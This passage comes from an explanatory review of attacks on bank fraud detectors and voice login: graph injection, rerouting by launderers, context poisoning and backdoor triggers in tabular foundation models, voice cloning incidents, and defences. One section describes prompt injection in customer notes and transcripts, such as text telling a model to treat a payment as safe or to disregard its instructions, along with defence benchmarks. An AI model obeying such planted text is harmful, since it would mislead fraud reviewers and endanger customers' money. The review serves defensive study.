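Larger gangs were harder to catch. On the news data, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. But the attacker could add more nodes for larger gangs, so size alone may not explain the difference. CARE-GNN still missed 80% of the frauds when the researchers placed the links at random, so careful planning of the links wasn't essential.

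None of these graphs contains payments, and the attacker could see every link, whereas a bank's customers can't normally see who else pays whom. The results are good evidence that added records can mislead a fixed model, but they are little help in estimating how often an outsider could do this to a bank.

### Rerouting laundered money

Money launderers know part of the payment graph because they created it. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic bank data to test what launderers could do by changing only that part. The simulated launderer redirects some of his illegal transfers to other accounts involved in laundering. He can't change a transfer's sender, amount or time, add new transfers, or alter anyone else's payments. He does have full knowledge of the detector and all the payments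 it uses.

Redirecting up to 5% of the illegal transfers lowered the detector's PR-AUC by less than 5%, while redirecting up to half of them lowered it by as much as a fifth. Random redirection did much less damage, so the launderer needs to know which transfers to move. A real launderer would know less about the detector and would probably do worse. They would also be limited by having to get the money to its intended recipients, which the experiment doesn't check.

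Training the detector on rerouted transfers removed most of the damage. Even when the attacker rerouted half of the illegal transfers, the loss was about the same as the undefended model's loss from random redirection. PR-AUC on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A bank could also watch for unusual patterns in the graph as a whole, such as money that travels in a circle. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if account i has paid account j and 0 otherwise. The number of circles of length c is then

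Tr(Aᶜ) / c, for c = 2 or 3

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of the matrix. Each diagonal entry counts the routes that leave an account and return to it after c payments. Dividing by c corrects for counting each circle once from every account in it.

In a separate test on artificial graphs, Heijmans and colleagues penalised the attack for changing these counts. A modest penalty kept the counts much closer to their original values and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The attacker rerouted 10% of all payments, and the detector's average PR-AUC across 11 patterns fell from 99% to 80%. Monitoring one known statistic may do little to stop an attacker who plans around it.

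### Why organised abuse is hard to hide

Attackers may find it harder to hide a pattern their business depends on. *JANUS* (2025), a study of graph injection, notes that added nodes can each look normal but together form a visible anomaly. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), by He and Loh of the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, offers an economic reason to expect such anomalies.

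One argument is that an organised group can't operate on a large scale, keep its costs low and spread its proceeds over many recipients all at once. Fake customer accounts get cheaper in bulk because scripts can create them. The drivers, merchants and bank accounts that receive the money don't get cheaper, because each needs a separate identity check or a willing accomplice. Groups therefore reuse a few recipients, and thousands of fake accounts pay the same small set.

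Their method looks for recipients with too many slightly suspicious customers. It starts with a weak signal, such as the use of a promotional code, that is common among fraudsters but also among honest customers. Suppose s of a recipient's t transactions carry the signal, and the rate across the whole platform is p. The method first adjusts the recipient's rate, then measures how far it lies above the normal rate:

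p̃ = (s + M·p) / (t + M)

z = (p̃ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / t)

Adding M imaginary transactions at the normal rate, where M is the average number of transactions per recipient, keeps a new driver with two discounted trips from looking fraudulent.

For example, if p is 10% and M is 50, a driver with 360 discounted trips out of 400 has an adjusted rate of 81% and a z of 47. The new driver with two discounted trips has a z of only 0.2. During periods without an attack, no recipient's z rose above about 30, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40.

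The method was tested on a case in which fake passengers used promotional codes to pay for invented trips with dishonest drivers. The figures come from one day at the height of the abuse.

| Rule | Precision | Known fraudsters found |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger used a promotional code | 16% | 99.8% |
| Driver's z is at least 10 | 91% | 99.6% |
| Driver's z is at least 40 | 94% | 90% |

In a second case, criminals used stolen credit cards to fund accounts and spent the money with dishonest merchants. The signal was use of a manipulated device. The method found all of the 56% of known fraudsters who had used one, but none of the others. Only 17% of the users it flagged were on the police list. The researchers later checked 20 of the 385 flagged users who were not on the list and found that Grab had deactivated all 20 accounts, with case notes consistent with payment fraud. From this, He and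 Loh estimate that at least 87% of the flagged users were fraudulent. That estimate may be somewhat high, since many of the bans came from later cases.

The concentration of payments seems to matter more than the formula. In a reconstruction of both cases, counting suspicious transactions per recipient picked out the same recipients as the formula at the threshold of 40. The formula helped more in simulated attacks on a public network of product reviews. There, 92% of the users it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 57% for counting. When the researchers made the simulated fraud very thinly connected, every method they tried failed.

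He and Loh acknowledge that evasion is possible. If the 400 trips in the example were spread evenly over four drivers, each would have a z of about 18. If the one driver also made 400 ordinary trips, his z would fall to 35. Both methods cost the group money, but He and Loh base their argument on how such costs generally behave and on earlier research on spam and other online crime, not on what another driver would charge.

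The argument is convincing for abuse that earns a little from each of thousands of accounts, but weaker for theft from bank accounts. In Carminati and colleagues' simulations, a single victim could lose thousands of euros, easily enough to pay for another recipient. According to He and Loh, their method may also miss infrequent, dispersed fraud. They didn't test it against an attacker who adds accounts to disguise the group, and they didn't compare it with a graph neural network on the same cases.

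### Copying a case with the wrong label

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables, most of them artificial. To judge a new payment, it predicts the payment's label in a single pass from a set of labelled past cases, called the context. The bank doesn't first train the model on its own data, so a false record in the context can affect the next decision.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest version of this attack on two such models, TabICL and TabPFN. The attacker knows the details of the case he wants the model to misjudge, and he overwrites one to five context rows with exact copies of that case that carry the wrong label. The study used 30 public data sets, including one of card payments, with at most 2,400 rows in the context. The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct prediction.

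| Wrongly labelled copies | TabICL, all data | TabPFN, all data | TabICL, card payments | TabPFN, card payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Correctly labeled copies reversed almost no decisions, so the false label caused the errors. Predictions for other cases hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

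TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote, which shows how one row can have so much influence. Each context row j receives a weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the wrong label is the total weight of the rows that carry it:

P(wrong) = Σ aⱼ, over all rows j with the wrong label

In the cases where a single copy reversed the decision, rows with the wrong label held 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards, the copy held 31%, which would not have been enough to decide the vote alone, but adding it also raised the weight of the genuine rows with that label to 45%. TabICL doesn't use such a vote. Instead, the copy moved the new case's embedding towards the average of the wrong class.

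Conventional models can be just as vulnerable. When Alparslan trained a random forest on the same poisoned rows, one copy reversed 99% of its correct predictions. The figure was 52% for CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, and 2% for logistic regression. However, a false row affects a trained model only after retraining, while it immediately affects a foundation model that takes its context from a live table, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards. If the bank fixes the context in advance, the attacker has to insert the row before then.

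Only five of the 30 card payments tested were frauds, so most of the successful attacks made a legitimate payment look fraudulent. A thief would want a fraudulent payment to look legitimate, and for that he would need a matching row marked "legitimate", for example from an almost identical theft that nobody had noticed. Matching it exactly would be difficult because the aggregated features change with every payment. Alparslan considers the attack easiest for someone who records cases and their outcomes and also submits a case of his own, which suggests an insider.

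In the study, checking the context for exact duplicates of each new case caught every copy, but it also flagged 2% of cases when there was no attack. The check would miss a row that was only similar to the new case. When the context already held a correctly labelled copy of the case, a single mislabelled copy never reversed the prediction.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested a hidden trigger in the context, which works like a backdoor planted in training. The researchers set certain fields to an unusual value in some context rows, labelled those rows harmless, and later put the same value into malicious cases. Ten altered rows out of 2,000 made TabPFN-2.5 accept 96% of the malicious cases and TabICL 99.7%. With 2% or more of the rows altered, both models accepted every malicious case but still judged ordinary cases correctly more than 99% of the time.

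The records were of network traffic, not payments. The assumption that an attacker can edit every field applies to a separate experiment, but the trigger attack also requires him to set the same fields in both the context and the new case. A thief can't do that directly if the bank calculates those fields. One version of the trigger used a value so extreme that a simple range check would probably catch it.

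The attack failed when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. The researchers filled up to 20% of the context with the cases most similar to the opposite class, and accuracy did not fall systematically. They tried only one way of choosing the rows, and the original task was very easy for the models, so a better selection method might still work.

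### Text that a model may treat as an instruction

Language models can also be misled by false evidence, and they can mistake text in a record for an instruction. A bank might use one to summarise a case file, a call transcript or the notes that customers attach to payments, and outsiders write or speak much of that text. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds an instruction to the text, such as a request to consider the payment safe. The instruction can sit in the file for months and take effect only when someone asks the model about the case.

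The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's text as one sequence of words. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that the model has to infer from meaning and context which parts are instructions, because it has no perfect built-in way to tell. An ordinary database, by contrast, stores a payment note in a field and never runs it as a command.

Developers can try to restore that separation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared several methods on general assistant tasks. The table shows how often injections succeeded when they told the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

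| Defence | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 52.9% |
| Markers around the outside text | 10.6% | 42.9% |
| A warning not to follow instructions in that text | 9.6% | 57.9% |
| Repeating the original task after the text | 9.2% | 53.8% |
| A filter that cleans the text first | 2.3% | 7.0% |

Markers and warnings did little to stop the attacks, probably because the model still has to interpret them like any other words. On a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, markers raised the attack success rate from 15% to 19%. Filtering worked much better and only slightly reduced the number of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o and Llama completed. GPT-4o and Llama date from 2024, and none of the tasks involved reviewing fraud alerts, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a bank's current system.

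A detector could look for injections and send suspicious text to a person, but it may learn the wrong clues. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests detectors on several versions of the same text, including an invoice with a hidden payment request, the same request without special formatting, and a clean invoice. A detector is reacting to formatting if it flags harmless text that looks suspicious, and to when the text arrives in the conversation if it flags the clean invoice. Both kinds of detector could raise false alarms about honest customers, and one that relies on formatting could also miss a plainly worded attack.

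Some assistants also keep notes for later sessions, so one injected sentence could affect many decisions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a test in which a forged customer comment on a shopping page contained an instruction to save a new payment address. GPT-5.4 didn't save it and completed the order correctly, using the official payment details on another product's page. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the assistant had correct details to compare the address with, which a reviewer's assistant may not have.

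Speech can carry instructions too. When a language model reads the transcript of a call, the caller's words reach it just as a written note would. Models that process audio directly may be exposed even without a transcript. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide spoken commands in audio that sounds harmless to people to influence a speaker verifier built on a language model. They describe research on these attacks as only beginning, so the risk to voice agents is plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

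The safest separation is to limit what the model can do. If it can summarise a case but can't release a payment or close an alert, an injected instruction can't move money by itself, though it could still distort the summary that a reviewer relies on. A false statement, such as a thief's label of "rent for March" on a transfer, could mislead even a model that never followed an outsider's instructions.

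## What has happened outside the laboratory?

In the best-known thefts involving imitated voices, the thieves fooled people rather than automated voice checks. Journalists have used cloned voices to get past speaker verification at banks and a government agency, but they were logging in to their own accounts. There is much less public evidence of attacks on fraud detectors or stored data, partly because outsiders rarely see enough to recognise such an attack.

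### Thefts that deceived people

Neither of two cases often cited as failures of voice authentication involved voice authentication. In 2019, criminals imitated an executive's voice to obtain a payment from an energy company. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a call with impostors. ABA Banking Journal (2026) uses what appears to be the Arup case to illustrate the threat that synthetic voices pose to banks. But the employee paid because the caller seemed to be the company's finance chief, so the case does not show how well a bank's speaker verification works.

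The same seems true of a theft from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters stole 95 million euros in a scheme that began in February 2026. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a deal abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the chairman knew the lawyer and recognised his voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the finance director sent the money on the chairman's instructions.

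Reuters cites two unnamed sources for the claim that the callers used AI. The claim is credible, but Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the bank has not confirmed it. Neither news report mentions a speaker verification system, and il Giornale, citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, says the fraudsters didn't have to break into any computer system.

An automated check may have limited the loss. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left, but it is unclear from either report whether software or staff noticed first. The transfers would have been hard for a fraud detector to catch, because authorised staff made them and a genuine urgent deal might have looked much the same.

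A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than 40 million euros, and investigators found another 13 million at a bank in Portugal. Reuters puts the missing amount at about 36 million, although subtracting the recovered sums from 95 million leaves about 42 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives Fideuram's loss as 39.5 million and dates the theft to 23–25 February. It also names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as victims of AI fraud.

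Criminals can succeed at this kind of deception without a cloned voice. Il Giornale lists earlier frauds, including thefts of 5.5 million euros from Sisal and 18 million from Maire Tecnimont, two large Italian companies, and describes the cloned voice as a step beyond them. In 2025, fraudsters used AI to imitate an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly 1 million euros, most of which he later recovered. A familiar voice probably makes an urgent request more convincing, but these cases can't show how many victims would have paid without it.

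Criminals have also used cloned voices to create false records. The Independent's *How criminals are cloning your voice with AI* (2026) reports a warning about unauthorised direct debits from National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body. The criminals cloned the voices of people who had answered a supposed lifestyle survey, then used fake recordings as proof that the victims had agreed to the payments. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* adds that the scam appeared to target older people.

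A fake recording of consent could also mislead whoever investigates the customer's complaint, leaving the fraudulent payment labelled as legitimate. This side effect is plausible, but the warning is about the theft itself.

### How common is voice fraud?

Banks and security companies publish figures showing rapid growth in voice fraud, but both have an interest in how the public sees the problem. ABA Banking Journal, a magazine for the American banking industry, reports that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025 and that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions increased about twentyfold in 2024. The second figure means little without the starting number, since a rise from 5 attacks to 100 would also be twentyfold.

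The same article reports that about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.13% of genuine calls would produce that many alerts even if no call was fraudulent. The figure also doesn't distinguish attempts to fool a speaker verification system from attempts to fool an employee.

Figures for prevented fraud have similar problems. According to Finextra's *HSBC's Voice ID prevents £249 million of attempted fraud*, HSBC UK said its voice login, used by 2.8 million active customers, had protected almost £249 million of customers' money in a year. To produce such an estimate, a bank has to assume how much each rejected caller would have stolen. The total is therefore weak evidence of the system's benefit unless the bank explains that assumption and reports how many fraudsters the system accepted.

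Deceiving customers may be the more urgent problem for many people. In testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing in July 2026, Benda (2026) listed AI-assisted account takeover among the threats to banks and consumers, but said the most immediate danger for many older Americans was more convincing impersonation scams. The known thefts fit this view, though impersonation is also easier to document because the victim can describe the call.

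### Journalists' tests of voice login

In an early test of bank voice login in May 2017, a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice without AI, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. HSBC said it would review ways to make the system more sensitive. It acknowledged that twins have similar voiceprints, but maintained that voice login had significantly reduced fraud and was more secure than PINs and passwords. The test is weak evidence of the risk from strangers, who rarely sound as much like the victim as a twin does.

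With voice cloning, an attacker no longer needs a voice that naturally resembles the victim's. In February 2023, the Vice journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI-generated copy of his voice (Biometric Update, *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*). He also supplied his date of birth, according to NewsNation's *Bank warns of voice-based AI scams*. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) reports that privacy advocates responded by urging banks to stop using voice authentication.

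A Guardian journalist in Australia got a similar result in March 2023 at Centrelink, the country's welfare payments service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 523* records that the journalist used AI-generated audio and a customer reference number to get into their own account. This public database collects harms and near-harms from AI, so its incident count can include tests in which nobody lost money.

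In a later test, Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax (*Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*). The clone also worked when she repeated the test at home with an ordinary speaker. This is some evidence for Kamel and colleagues' argument that cloned speech still works when played aloud.

Vahl called from her registered phone number, so a criminal would also have needed her phone. She doesn't report moving any money. Santander replied that it had seen no fraud from voice login and that it used further checks depending on what the customer asked for. Halifax called voice login an "optional security measure" and said its layered approach gave customers the right level of protection. Both banks claimed voice login was more secure than traditional checks based on what a customer knows.

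These replies are reasonable about transfers, but a criminal who gets past the voice check can also learn information that might help him persuade the customer to send the money herself. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a caller claiming to be from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

The journalists' tests are good evidence that voice clones can pass deployed systems, but they don't show how often. Each test covered only one or two institutions, the journalists had easy access to their own voices and personal details, and a failed attempt would have been less newsworthy. Hong and colleagues' laboratory acceptance rates are based on many more attempts, but those attempts didn't go through a bank's complete login process.

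Confirmed criminal use is harder to find. Friends Against Scams, a British awareness campaign, warns that criminals can use voice clips from social media to pass voice recognition in phone banking, but this warning is not a documented case of theft.

Records of real incidents can be ambiguous. *DRN 6016844*, a 2025 case decided by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles British customers' disputes with banks, concerns an HSBC customer who said an impostor had phoned the bank and ordered a debit card to his old address. The bank refunded £10,160 in cash withdrawals. The ombudsman's investigator concluded that the caller must have had the customer's telephone banking security details. The theft could have involved no voice check, so it would be wrong to count the case as a failure of speaker verification.

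### Who kept voice login?

Organisations have not generally abandoned voice login in response to the tests. HSBC kept it after the 2017 test, and in *Create your voiceprint*, Services Australia still invites Centrelink customers to enrol. The agency says its system can detect impersonators and recordings but offers no supporting test results, so customers can't judge how well it would handle newer cloned voices.

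Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has expanded its use of voice biometrics. Its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) set out a plan to extend voiceprint enrolment to five groups of phone lines between July and November 2025, starting with income tax collected through employers. HMRC expected this to strengthen security, reduce fraud and save time. The Australian Taxation Office also continues to use voice login, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026).

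Other organisations are adding checks or changing suppliers. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks working on combining voice with a PIN or security question, and on detectors for synthetic speech. In June 2025, Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reported that Amazon was withdrawing the Voice ID service it sold to call centres. Amazon recommended a replacement voice authentication service from the security company Pindrop and offered a way to transfer existing voice data.

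Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. The claim is convincing for systems that accept a matching voice with no other check, but too broad for systems that also require a registered phone or detect most synthetic speech. One successful attack on such a system wouldn't show that it had become useless.

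The agencies' own documents also give some information about how bad data might enter their systems and how long it might stay:

| Organisation | If a customer's voice changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Centrelink | The agency says the existing voiceprint should still work | The enrolment recording, even after deleting the voiceprint |
| Australian Taxation Office | The customer can delete the voiceprint and enrol again | An anonymised voiceprint for up to 18 months after a deletion request, in some cases |
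| HMRC | The customer withdraws consent, waits for overnight deletion and enrols again | The voiceprint for seven years, with a request to renew consent every three |

At the two tax authorities, customers replace an outdated voiceprint by enrolling again. Although customer notices may leave out technical details, this suggests that accepted calls don't gradually change the stored voiceprint. If they don't, an attacker couldn't use the gradual drift that Lovisotto and colleagues demonstrated with faces. Centrelink keeps the enrolment audio, which could help an investigator find out whether someone else's voice was used to create a suspicious voiceprint.

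### Has anyone poisoned a deployed system?

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of data poisoning. They come mainly from news reports, consumer warnings and individual complaints, which are unlikely to include one. Court records, regulators' files and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, could contain cases that never reached the news.

It is also hard to show that someone manipulated a fraud detector. Every completed theft gets past whatever screening the bank uses, but the detector may have made an ordinary mistake. In the HSBC case, the withdrawals continued for almost four weeks, and the customer said he discovered them only by chance. To call this input manipulation, an investigator would need evidence that the thief chose the withdrawals to avoid an alert.

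The same withdrawals could have accidentally left false records in the bank's data if the bank treated them as genuine until the customer complained. Fraud models almost certainly learn from some such records, but that is different from a criminal deliberately poisoning the data.

A lack of confirmed cases might mean that such attacks are rare. Criminals who can persuade someone to send money have little reason to spend weeks influencing a model. The fraudsters at Fideuram obtained 95 million euros by deceiving a few people, far more than the simulated thieves in Paladini and colleagues' study stole, though one exceptional theft is a poor guide to typical earnings.

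Poisoning may also go undetected, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs and a new enrolment erases an altered voiceprint. When a bank discovers a theft, it can refund the customer and correct the label without investigating whether the false record affected other decisions.

Even a bank that finds poisoning may not tell the public. In the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN 6253088*, a customer complained that Halifax wouldn't explain why voice recognition was unavailable to him. The ombudsman found it reasonable for the bank not to discuss its security systems with customers. Such secrecy can protect a system from attackers, but it also keeps evidence from researchers. A poisoned training set would be much easier to conceal than the 95 million euro Fideuram theft, and even that became public only seven months after it happened. The bank cited only personal reasons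 when its chairman resigned in March.

A rough calculation shows how little a lack of public cases can prove. Suppose a bank notices one poisoning attack in five, correctly identifies the cause in one in five of those, and publishes one in five of the cases it identifies. Each attack then has a 0.8% chance of becoming public. If there had been 100 attacks, the chance that none became public would be:

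(1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

With only ten attacks, the chance of finding no public cases would be about 92%. Finding none would therefore favour ten attacks over 100 by only about two to one. The three rates are invented, and if they were higher, finding no cases would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare. If half of all attacks became public, for example, at least one of ten would almost certainly be known.

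## Which defences work across these systems, and what do they cost?

Nobody knows how common these attacks are, so a bank can't easily justify a separate defence against each one. Guardian detects mixed voiceprints and SpeechGuard detects audio triggers, but neither would catch a thief adding extra payments to an account's history. Broader controls restrict who can change data, set when a model is trained on it and specify what a caller must prove. These controls work against several attacks, and many also reduce ordinary fraud.

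| Control | What it blocks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel at enrolment | An impostor enrolling as the customer | Someone who swaps the recordings afterwards | Customers who can't complete the check |
| Records of where data came from | Changes made after collection | Data that was bad when it arrived | Storage, and good files discarded |
| Frozen baselines | Gradual drift in a voiceprint or history | Errors already in the baseline | False alarms when a customer really changes |
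| Wait before retraining | Thefts that victims report in time | Unnoticed thefts, and altered histories | Slower response to new fraud |
| Comparison with the previous model | Broad damage to the model | Backdoors, and attacks on a few customers | Expert time |
| Second factor | Most attacks on the voice check | Infected phones and deceived customers | Customers without a suitable device |
| Confirmation or delay | Payments the customer didn't order | Payments she was persuaded to make | Honest payments held up |
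| Fewer scores and attempts | Attacks that need many queries | Good clones and surrogate models | Honest callers locked out without an explanation |

### Checking data when it arrives

If a service asks only for a name and date of birth before it records a new voiceprint, anyone who knows those details can enrol their own voice under the customer's name. If the customer must also approve the enrolment in the bank's app or at a branch, an impostor has to control the customer's phone or deceive the staff. Customers with no smartphone and no branch nearby may have to do without voice login.

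This check wouldn't stop the attack that Li and colleagues simulated, in which the real customer enrols but an attacker replaces half of her recordings in transit to the service. A test login wouldn't reveal the swap either, since she would probably still match an evenly mixed voiceprint. The service would have to protect the connection and compare the recordings with one another before averaging them.

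For training audio, the main control is a record of each file's origin. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends attaching a cryptographic hash to every file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. A developer can recompute the hash after downloading a file and discard the file if the two codes don't match.

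Hashes matter most for collections that list web addresses instead of storing the files. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put something else at the address. The NSA guidance estimates that controlling enough of a large collection to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Those collections hold images, but a list of links to speech would have the same weakness.

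A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone computed the hash. Checking it doesn't help if a volunteer uploads a recording that already contains a trigger. The hash also changes if a website recompresses its audio, so the developer loses some good files. For web pages with no trusted original, the agencies suggest accepting a caption only if many sites pair it with the same image. That seems less useful for speech, because most recordings of ordinary people probably appear in only one place.

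Records of where a payment came from do little to stop fraudulent payments. The bank already knows which account, device and session a transfer came from, but a thief who controls the customer's device can leave much the same record as the customer would. These records are more useful afterwards, when the bank can look up other payments from the same session and correct their labels.

### Limiting changes to stored data

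The NSA and its partners also recommend an append-only log, in which corrections become new entries and the old ones stay. Whoever makes a change signs it, and the developer stops a training run if the database fails its certificate check. This makes it much harder for an insider to swap a voiceprint or relabel a case undetected. Outsiders mostly alter data through ordinary use, such as a payment, a login or a dispute, and the log would record those as normal entries.

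A service can limit drift by keeping the original voiceprint as a frozen baseline and refusing updates that move too far from it. In the earlier example of drift, with a threshold of 0.6 and two voices at right angles, the voiceprint accepts the intruder's natural voice once its similarity to the original has fallen to 0.8. If the service refuses any update that would take the similarity below 0.85, this intruder never gets in with his own voice. But if the two voices have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the voiceprint has to drift only to 0.94 before it accepts him, so a limit of 0.85 is too loose. A stricter limit would protect more customers, but more of them would have to enrol again as their voices aged.

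*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets the rules for logging in to US government services. A service may update a stored biometric reference to follow real changes in the user, but the guidelines require a time limit on such updates. The service must erase the new samples immediately afterwards. This protects privacy but leaves an investigator without the sample that caused a suspicious change, so the safest remedy may be to restore the original enrolment.

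For payments, a bank can compare a customer's average payment over the last 30 days with the average over the 30 days before. In the earlier example, a customer's 20 payments averaged 50 euros until a thief added ten of 1,400 euros each, which raised her recent average to 500 euros. If her average in the previous 30 days was also about 50 euros, the gap is a warning. But a customer who has just started renovating her house would trigger the same warning, and a thief who waits another month would get his payments into the older average too.

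### Waiting before retraining

Waiting before retraining gives victims time to report a theft before it enters the training data as a legitimate payment. Paladini and colleagues simulated a thief who steals a little, waits for the bank to retrain on his accepted transfers and then raises the amounts. A longer wait would probably help by forcing him to keep control of each account for longer, though they didn't test this. Waiting wouldn't protect the aggregated features, which include each accepted payment immediately.

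The wait also delays learning about new fraud. Suppose a bank retrains weekly, faces 100 frauds a week, and catches 90% of frauds whose method appears in its training data and 30% of the rest. Each week, fraudsters replace a fifth of their methods.

Without a wait, the newest training data is from the previous week, and 80% of this week's frauds use methods that were already in use then. With a 30-day wait, the newest data is from five weeks ago, and the share is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The detector's recall is then:

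No wait: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 78%

30-day wait: 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 50%

Suppose also that victims report 25% of the missed frauds before the next weekly retraining and 90% within 30 days. Any fraud still unreported at retraining enters the training data as "legitimate".

| Rule | Frauds missed each week | Missed frauds that enter training as "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 22 | 16 or 17 |
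| 30-day wait for all data | 50 | 5 |
| 30-day wait, except for confirmed frauds | At best 22 | At best 2 |

Delaying all data is not worthwhile here, because it keeps about 12 false labels a week out of the training data but lets through 28 more frauds. Using confirmed frauds immediately and delaying everything else works much better, because a thief's accepted transfers are still held back from training. The figures in the last row are optimistic, since the bank would have confirmed only nine or ten of the 20 frauds that used the newest methods, and the detector might need more examples.

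Exempting only confirmed frauds from the month's delay has two drawbacks. Honest customers' new habits still take a month to reach the training data, so false alarms about a newly popular shop would last longer. A customer who falsely disputes a purchase can also get a wrong label into the training data immediately, unless a reviewer has to confirm the fraud first. The numbers in this example are invented, and real reports of fraud can arrive much later, as some of Microsoft's chargebacks did.

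### Comparing the new model with the old one

Before releasing a retrained model, a bank can test it on cases that experts have checked by hand and that are never used for training. Checking these cases takes a lot of expert time. Experts had manually inspected the two main data sets in the Milan study, which together hold more than a million transfers. Even at ten seconds per transfer, this would take about 2,900 hours. A test set can be far smaller, but the bank has to renew it as customers and frauds change, and each renewal could let in a bad record.

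A targeted attack would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, and a backdoor would be even harder. Paladini and colleagues' simulated thief had 30 victims, and the more recent of those two data sets covers 58,504 customers. If the victims make as many transfers as the average customer, a model that misjudged all of their transfers would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

The bank can learn more from individual decisions that have changed. It can run the old and new models on the same recent payments and review those that the old model flagged but the new one accepts. If 50 of 10,000 transfers fall into this group, reviewers can check them all, which is far more practical than looking for missed frauds at random. This fails if poisoned data had already affected the old model, so the bank should also keep an even older version for comparison.

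The NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be natural drift, and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is reasonable for crude attacks but risky for fraud. The thief in Paladini and colleagues' simulation who starts small and raises the amounts after each retraining would look like drift, while a sudden rise in spending at Christmas might look like an attack. Filters that remove unusual training records have a similar weakness, because these frauds imitate the victim's own payments.

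### Asking for more than a matching voice

A second factor, such as a secret key stored on the customer's registered phone, protects against nearly every attack on the voice check, including clones, adversarial audio, mixed voiceprints and backdoors. Hong and colleagues' most successful clones passed a strict verifier 83% of the time. If a criminal with such a clone also controlled the customer's phone in 1% of cases, fewer than 1% of attempts would succeed. This assumes that passing the voice check and controlling the phone are independent, which may be wrong for criminals who infect phones first and then choose victims from among the phones' owners.

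How well an authentication factor protects an account depends on its type. NIST doesn't count codes that customers type in as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can get a code from the customer and pass it on. It classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation using them must offer an alternative, warn its users and plan for a replacement. An easy procedure for lost phones can undo the protection, since a criminal with a cloned voice can claim to have lost the phone.

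Confirmation through another channel protects payments as well as logins. If the bank's app shows the recipient and the amount, the customer can stop a transfer she didn't order, even if the fraud detector classified it as normal. This helps much less if she believes the transfer is genuine. At Fideuram, authorised staff sent the money themselves and would probably have confirmed it. Calling the supposed chief executive back on a known number might have exposed the fraud.

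Delaying unusual payments gives victims time to change their minds and the bank time to investigate. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection evolving beyond onboarding into continuous financial trust* quotes executives from J.P. Morgan and Accenture who say faster payment systems leave less time for either. The same article describes products that keep checking the voice throughout a call. These could catch a criminal who takes over halfway through, but they would also have more chances to reject an honest caller.

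If the fraud detector alone decides which payments to delay, a thief who fools it also avoids the delay. A fixed rule, such as holding every large first payment to a recipient for a day, is harder to fool. In Carminati and colleagues' simulation, the money always had to go to an account the customer had never paid, so this rule would have applied whatever the model's score. The rule should also cover recently added recipients and the total sent to them, because otherwise the thief could send a small payment first or split the large one. A fixed rule isn't trained on payment data, so nobody can poison it through retraining. However, it would delay many honest payments, such as a deposit on a flat.

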